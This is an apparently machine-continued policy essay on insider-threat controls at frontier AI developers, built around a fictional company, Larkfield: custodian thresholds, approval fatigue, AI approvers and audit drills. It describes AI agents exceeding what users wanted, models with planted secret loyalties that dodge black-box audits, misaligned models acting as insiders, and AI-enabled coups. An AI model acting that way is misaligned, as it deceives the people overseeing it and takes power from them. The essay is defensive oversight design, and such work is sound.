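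The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (July 2025) addresses insiders most directly. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They should also check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights, and guard against models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

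Anthropic signed the code, but its exclusion of sophisticated insiders is hard to reconcile with the code unless protection against basic insiders is enough to comply. Anthropic's policy doesn't resolve this question, because it leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification by people inside or outside the company. Modification matters because an employee could do great harm by changing a model, even if it never leaves the company. The law lets companies redact details for security reasons if they explain the redactions. It sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require an outside audit, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak controls.

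These rules draw substantially on the companies' own work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The frameworks gave lawmakers a workable starting point, but lawmakers could easily have inherited the companies' omissions too, since a framework concerned with theft gives them little reason to think about lockout.

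In a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before they have a standard to audit against. They could use that month to count the people who can access each company's model weights and the exceptions to its approval rules, which would give later audits the baseline that the NSA lacked.

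## Designing and testing administrator controls at a frontier AI developer

Auditors who start work at an AI company before anyone has written a standard for their audits will need some idea of what good controls look like. The example here is Larkfield, a fictional frontier developer with 900 employees, including 300 researchers and 14 administrators. It rents its computers from a cloud provider. A real developer would have to substitute its own figures.

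### What Larkfield's administrators can reach

The administrators run five systems, and one person acting alone could do serious harm in any of them.

| System | What a rogue administrator could do | Larkfield's main control |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system, which holds everyone's accounts and groups | Create accounts, join any group, delete colleagues | Only a separate service can add or delete administrators, after two people agree |
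| Logs of internal model use | Hide who used a model and for what | Copies go to an outside organisation as events happen |
| Model weights | Copy a model or tamper with it | Storage staff handle encrypted files, and another team holds the keys |
| Training clusters, the groups of computers that train models | Change what a model learns, or destroy weeks of work | Clusters run only code that a second person has reviewed |
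| Live system prompts | Change the answers that every customer gets | The software running the model rejects a prompt without two people's digital signatures |

Most of these controls come from cases where they were missing. Daniel Rhyne deleted his colleagues' accounts, Nickolas Sharp shortened the time Ubiquiti kept its logs, Edward Snowden could read the files he moved, and someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt without review.

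Encryption doesn't stop an administrator from replacing one model with another. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) recommends taking a checksum of a model's weights straight after training and keeping it in several safe places, so that any later tampering can be detected.

### Why the identity system comes first

The other four systems rely on the identity system to identify who is making a request and which groups that person belongs to. Suppose the weights store releases a decryption key when two members of the "weights approvers" group agree. An administrator of the identity system can create an account for an invented employee, register a spare security key in that name, add that account and his own to the group, and approve his own request from both. The weights store would record two approvals and work as designed, as the server that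 Ruth administered did. Because a two-person rule counts accounts, it depends on whoever decides which accounts belong to which people.

Larkfield therefore secures the identity system before it spends much on the others. Before a new account can join a sensitive group, the payroll office has to confirm that the account belongs to a real employee. The identity administrators can't edit the payroll.

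The identity system also depends on its host machine and backups, and an administrator of either could replace it with an older version, as Joshua Schulte did with the CIA's Confluence. Larkfield traces these dependencies down to the root account at its cloud provider. No employee should be able to use that account alone, but staff must still be able to use it when everything else has failed, including the identity system.

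### How many custodians should have to agree

Larkfield divides the root password among several custodians, who keep their shares offline. If *k* of *n* custodians must agree, any *k* of them can seize control together, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block everyone else by refusing to agree or by losing their shares. Raising *k* makes seizure harder, but it also makes blocking easier unless the company adds custodians.

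Suppose Larkfield can reach each custodian within an hour 90% of the time, and one custodian's absence has nothing to do with another's. A rule that requires both of two custodians works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With three custodians, of whom two must agree, there are two ways to succeed:

- All three are reachable: 0.9³ = 72.9%.
- Exactly two are reachable: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, because any of the three could be the one missing.

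Together these make 97.2%. For three of five, the chances of reaching exactly five, four and three people are 59.0%, 32.8% and 7.3%, which add up to 99.1%. In general, if *p* is the chance of reaching one custodian, the chance of reaching at least *k* of *n* custodians is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*.

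If a control requires every keyholder to take part, losing one key can lock everyone out. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an online election at an association of cryptographers, in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to change the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee permanently lost his part of the key, and the association had to hold the election again. According to heise online's *WTF*, these experts had thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

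For the rerun, the association required only two of the three keys. It also replaced the trustee, who had resigned, and promised clearer written procedures, according to Turner. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule had prevented. One suggested requiring three of five keys. Abuse would then again take three people, and the system would still work if two keys were lost, but the association would have to find five suitable trustees.

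Larkfield can divide its password using Shamir's secret sharing. For a two-of-three rule, a computer draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at a number representing the password, then gives each custodian one point on the line. Any two custodians can use their points to redraw the line and find the number. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. A three-of-five rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Combining the points leaves the whole password on the computer used, so the custodians must change the password and issue new shares after every use.

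### When custodians share an office or a manager

The 99.1% figure is too optimistic if the custodians tend to be absent at the same time, for example because their building loses power or their whole team is at a retreat. Suppose such events make all five unreachable 5% of the time. For each custodian to remain reachable 90% of the time overall, each must be reachable 94.7% of the rest of the time. The results change as follows.

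| Rule | Who can seize control | Who can block it | Agreement possible if absences are independent | Agreement possible with 5% shared absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Both | Any 1 | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| 3 of 3 | All 3 | Any 1 | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| 2 of 3 | Any 2 | Any 2 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 3 of 5 | Any 3 | Any 3 | 99.1% | 94.9% |

Shared absences help a rule that requires every custodian, because the absences overlap more, but they hurt rules that rely on spare custodians. When three of five custodians must agree, shared absences make failures about six times as common, and Larkfield can't raise availability above 95% by adding custodians in the same office. It should instead have no more than two of the five in any one place, so that an event there leaves at least three to agree.

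If three custodians report to the same manager, that manager may be able to pressure all three into agreeing or refusing. One person would then control a decision that requires three signatures.

Larkfield requires three of its five custodians to agree, but any choice of custodians leaves a risk. If at least three are employees, the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answers, might pressure them. Otherwise, at least three are outsiders, who could take over the company's systems without an employee. Larkfield picks two employees from different offices, a non-executive director, a partner at its law firm and a partner at its auditors. It accepts the second risk because three outsiders from separate organisations would have to organise a conspiracy, whereas the chief executive might only have to instruct three employees. Replacing a custodian also takes three custodians' agreement,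 since anybody who could appoint custodians freely would control the account.

An hour is too long to wait when an intruder is copying files, so any administrator can immediately suspend an account or cut an outgoing connection. Larkfield needs the root account only when its ordinary administrators have lost control or can't be trusted with it.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper about civilian control of governments that depend on AI, argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every recovery path. This applies equally to companies. Larkfield can recover control through the root account, an offline copy of the identity system, or the cloud provider's procedure for customers who have lost access. When it checks these paths, it finds that its head of infrastructure could block all three. She runs the mailbox through which the provider confirms root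 logins, makes the offline copies, and is the provider's only contact for lost accounts.

Larkfield lists everyone who could disable each path, then looks for the smallest group that includes at least one person from every list, which is known as a hitting-set problem. With three paths, Larkfield can solve it by hand. It gives the mailbox to the law firm, has the security office make the copies, and names the chair of the board as the provider's contact. Blocking every path now takes three people who don't work together. Larkfield also switches off password resets by e-mail, which would have let one person bypass the custodians.

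### Approvals given without reading

Every two-person rule depends on the second person paying attention. Much of the evidence from 2026 on whether people do comes from coding tools, whose users approve or refuse actions an AI agent proposes.

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

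The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an administrator guarding a company's most valuable files. But other research also suggests that people approve too much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people write their own rules for an agent in a simulated working day. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions the agent carried out beyond its task. Only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) believed that they read permission requests carefully, and people probably overestimate how careful they are.

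None of these studies tested colleagues approving each other's requests for administrator access. Refusing a colleague is more awkward than refusing a machine, but colleagues' requests for this access are also rarer and more obviously serious. The findings are therefore more useful for designing approvals than for predicting how often Larkfield's will fail.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those users probably just wanted a different plan, but they had evidently read the one they rejected. Larkfield therefore asks its second approver to judge a whole job, such as moving a model to a new cluster, instead of each of the job's 60 commands.

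It also forbids some actions outright, such as copying a complete set of weights to a laptop. Nobody at Larkfield needs to do this, so a tired colleague is never asked to approve it. In the simulated day, 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules told the agent to ask them each time about private data, and only ten chose "never", which would have blocked every improper use of that data without preventing any necessary work.

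Each remaining request has to show the approver what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A Larkfield approver should see "copies 2 terabytes of weights to a server outside the company", not only the line of code that does it.

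Even a clear description may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). An administrator could ask on Monday for a new storage area, on Wednesday to copy a model there for testing, and on Friday to give an outside partner access to the area. Each request is ordinary, but together they give the partner access to the model. Larkfield's form therefore lists the requester's other recent changes to the same systems. An approval covers only the exact commands the approver saw, and any later edit cancels it.

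Before reading the requester's explanation, the approver writes a sentence predicting what the change will do. This step draws on *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which surveyed 239 software practitioners about code review. For code written by AI, respondents valued independent reasoning above tests and explanations, and wanted a clearly responsible human. The survey recorded stated preferences and did not observe respondents at work, but a written prediction is at least harder than a simple approval to produce without reading the change.

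Finally, Larkfield's auditor plants an improper request every two weeks, and stops it before it takes effect if the approvers approve it. If the approvers refuse the first 20, Larkfield can be fairly confident that they catch at least 86% of requests like these, because approvers with a lower rate would refuse all 20 less than 5% of the time.

### Slower research and too few administrators

Researchers will object that approvals slow them down, and whether they are right depends on what needs approval. If Larkfield required a second person to approve every job on its clusters, 300 researchers starting 20 jobs a day would generate 6,000 requests. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 200 hours a day, the full-time work of 25 people. Reviewers would not read the requests properly, and researchers would find ways around the rule.

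Larkfield expects about 40 requests a week for copying weights, changing access rules or editing live prompts. At ten minutes each, they take less than seven hours of other people's time. Researchers can run and fine-tune (further train) models inside the clusters without asking anyone. Fine-tuning produces new weights, so these stay inside the clusters under the same controls as the originals. Forethought gives another reason to keep the controls quick: a leader will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that barely affects productivity.

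The shortage of skilled people is a harder problem. If each of the five systems needs at least two administrators and nobody works on two systems, Larkfield needs ten of its 14 administrators before allowing for holidays. A company with six administrators couldn't staff all five systems this way. It could let the same people run the clusters, the weights store and the prompts, but should keep separate administrators for the identity system and for the logs, because someone who runs both could grant himself access and erase the evidence.

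Approvers don't have to be administrators, though. Checking that a request matches an approved project takes less skill than carrying out the request, so a research manager or a member of the legal team can do the check after a day's training. They would miss a cleverly disguised command, so a specialist should review changes to the identity system, even if Larkfield has to hire one from outside.

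### An AI system as the second approver

An AI system can read all 6,000 requests without getting tired. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, the Claude Code feature in which a model screens each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Adding the human check would have made little difference. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers evidently found those commands harder to spot too, which makes a second, inattentive reviewer even less useful than it appears.

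These results come from the company that sells the product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports a harder test, in which the screening missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This weakness matters a great deal at Larkfield, where approvers mainly decide whether somebody had the authority to make a request.

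Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the screening model so that the agent can't use them to get something approved. Larkfield could similarly hide an administrator's reasons from its AI approver, but the approver would then have no information about a genuine emergency. In both posts, Anthropic recommends careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure changes.

An AI approver also has administrators. Anyone who can edit its prompt can tell it to approve their own requests, and would then control both approvals. The people who run the approver must therefore be different from the people whose requests it checks, and changes to its prompt need two human signatures.

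The model itself may be untrustworthy. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI models to human insiders, because both may pursue goals the organisation didn't intend and hide what they are doing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that developers are delegating more of their research to agents and could give a misaligned agent an employee's permissions. If an agent asks for access and another copy of the same model approves the request, any fault in the model could affect both copies.

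Larkfield's AI approver can block a request or send it back with a question, but its approval doesn't count towards the two human approvals required for any irreversible action. A faulty or compromised model can therefore delay work but can't release anything. Anthropic tested AI screening on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's coding agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, Larkfield's 40 weekly requests would produce one false alarm about every six weeks, though administrators' requests may be harder to judge than coding commands. The root account's custodians can override the veto, and the outside log records each override.

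### If AI removes the need for other people

A two-person rule works because the second person might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that protection in companies and whole countries. They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who can resist. Sufficiently capable AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people. The head of an AI company could also have those systems build secret loyalties into later models, which the company might then supply to an army. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves.

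The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking. The three did not think such AI existed when they wrote in April 2025, but a simple version of what they describe could happen at Larkfield much sooner. If the chief executive replaced the administrators and approvers with agents that followed his instructions, the company would still record two approvals for every request, but he would control both.

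Daniel Filan interviewed Davidson for episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). Among other objections, Filan thought word would get out if a company asked its staff to help with a coup, particularly since people often move between AI companies. Davidson agreed that such a request would backfire. The exchange supports keeping people in these jobs, since the danger Davidson describes comes from having no staff left to ask.

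Filan also doubted that a leader would trust an AI trained to be secretly loyal, because an AI that could deceive everybody else might be deceiving the leader too. Davidson replied that a company might have good evidence that its model was loyal, and that companies may release models widely without worrying much about such deception. He accepted that the fear would restrain a leader who took misalignment seriously. This restraint depends on the leader's judgement, and Larkfield's controls are meant to work when that judgement is poor.

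The paper recommends training AI systems to follow the law instead of one person. Filan replied that this could make institutions too rigid, since some good changes, including American independence, began with breaking the law. Davidson conceded that even a careful version might lock in too much. A company faces a smaller form of this problem because no rule covers every situation. This is one reason Larkfield lets people override its AI approver.

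One reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested that leaders who fear a coup may put their own allies in charge of oversight. Larkfield's rule for replacing custodians is partly a defence against this. Another reader was as worried about hackers impersonating a trusted insider as about the insiders themselves.

A third reader made the more radical objection that stopping human coups might do more harm than good if a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover and be only a tenth as bad. One reply was that a person attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with power while having few people to help control it, which would make an AI takeover easier. The two sides agreed that each safeguard should be judged by its effect on both dangers. Larkfield's safeguards do well by that standard because independent approvers and outside logs restrict a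 rogue model as much as a rogue executive.

Forethought accepts that some determined leaders could abolish the safeguards but gives three reasons to have them anyway. First, other powerful people would lose out if some safeguards were removed, and could resist. Second, safeguards that impose little burden are hard to argue against. Third, many people would seize power only if it were easy, so removing the easy opportunity might be enough to stop them. The third reason fits the known cases of rogue administrators less well, since most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues planned their attacks.

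Hadshar has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says that checks and balances that evolved for people may not work at the speed of AI. At Larkfield, the two-person rule could stop working without the chief executive abolishing it, if agents made so many changes that people approved them in batches of a thousand.

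Larkfield adopts two rules in response. First, all agents that take instructions from the same person count as that person, so a chief executive with 1,000 agents still supplies only one approval. Second, the custodians and second approvers remain human even when AI could do their jobs more cheaply, and if agents produce more requests than people can read, the requests wait.

Davidson also suggested having two developers' AI systems check each other, since both are unlikely to be loyal to the same person. Larkfield could use another company's model as its approver, but a competitor would then see what Larkfield's administrators do. This approach would be more reliable than testing Larkfield's own model from outside, because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that such tests usually missed loyalties that researchers had planted.

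### Four drills

Larkfield can't tell from its written rules whether any of this works, so twice a year it runs four drills, at times its outside auditor chooses. Staff know that drills happen but not when, and nobody faces discipline for failing one. The auditor writes down the pass marks beforehand so managers can't adjust them to fit the results.

| Drill | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Remove an administrator without warning | No new logins after 5 minutes, and no working access of any kind after 30 |
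| Regain control without the lead administrator | Three custodians respond within 1 hour, and a new administrator makes a test change within 4 |
| Try to change the log settings | One person's change has no effect, and somebody phones that person within 30 minutes |
| Have an executive ask for an exemption | Nobody grants it, and the board's chair hears of it the same day |

**Removing an administrator.** This test measures how long it takes to revoke an administrator's access. The auditor picks an administrator at random, so that the choice implies no suspicion, and starts a timer. A script then tries each of the person's known logins, keys and open sessions every minute. It also checks whether any AI agents the person started are still running, since they may hold their own keys. The outside log shows the time of the last successful attempt.

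The script can't try a route that nobody has listed, so Larkfield pays the removed administrator to spend the afternoon trying to get back in, with a bonus for each route found. Routes the administrator created don't earn a bonus, because that would reward people for planting them. The drill can also fail by breaking something. If a nightly training job stops because it ran under the administrator's own account, Larkfield learns that it was depending on that person. Larkfield also needs to check the log after a suspiciously fast result, because somebody may have heard about the drill and prepared for it the day before.

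**Regaining control.** On a Saturday night, the auditor deletes every administrator account on a disconnected copy of the identity system. With the lead administrator's phone off, the custodians must assemble the password for a practice root account and restore the system. Someone other than the lead must then create an account and make a harmless change.

The most likely failures are an unreadable share, a custodian on a plane, or instructions stored on the system that is down. Timing the test exposes all of these. The test also fails if the team has to phone the lead for a forgotten detail. Timing may not reveal this, so the auditor checks the lead's phone afterwards. Larkfield also makes a one-minute test call to each custodian every month. If they answer 32 of 40 calls over eight months, the true answer rate is nearer 80% than 90%, and the chance of reaching at least three of the five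 custodians falls from 99.1% to 94.2%. If the same people keep missing calls together, the real chance is lower still.

To test the controls on log settings, a log administrator tries, with the auditor's written approval, to cut the retention period of a dummy log from two years to one day. She first tries alone, and the system should refuse. She then gets the required second approval and tries again. The change should then apply only to future records, and the outside organisation that keeps the copies should receive a record of both attempts.

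If the first attempt succeeds, the shortened period will be visible in the settings. The drill can also fail if the system correctly refuses but nobody calls, perhaps because the alert went to a mailbox that no one reads or to the log administrator herself. Larkfield's control would then stop a careless administrator but let a determined one keep trying indefinitely.

In one drill, the chief executive phones an administrator and asks for a copy of the weights without the usual second approval, perhaps saying that an important investor is waiting. Only the chief executive, the auditor and the board's chair know it is a drill. The administrator should decline and refer the request to the chair. This is also the right response to an impostor, so the administrator doesn't have to work out whether the caller is really the chief executive. Later, the chief executive gives the same order to one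 of the company's AI agents.

If somebody grants the exemption, the access log records it. If somebody refuses but tells no one, the chair can spot the omission by comparing the referrals received with the auditor's list of calls. Failing to report is serious because an executive who hears "no" from one administrator can try the other 13. Staff may come to assume that every strange request is a drill, which does no harm as long as they refuse and report it. To check that they haven't learned to refuse everything, the auditor also has the chief executive make some proper requests, which they should fulfil promptly.

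This drill needs the chief executive's cooperation. One who won't take part has given the board a reason to ask why.

Publishing detailed results would show a rogue employee which routes stay open longest. For the same reason, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers send most of their evidence about insider threats to regulators in confidence. Larkfield gives its regulator and auditor everything, and publishes the pass marks, the number of drills and how many it failed.
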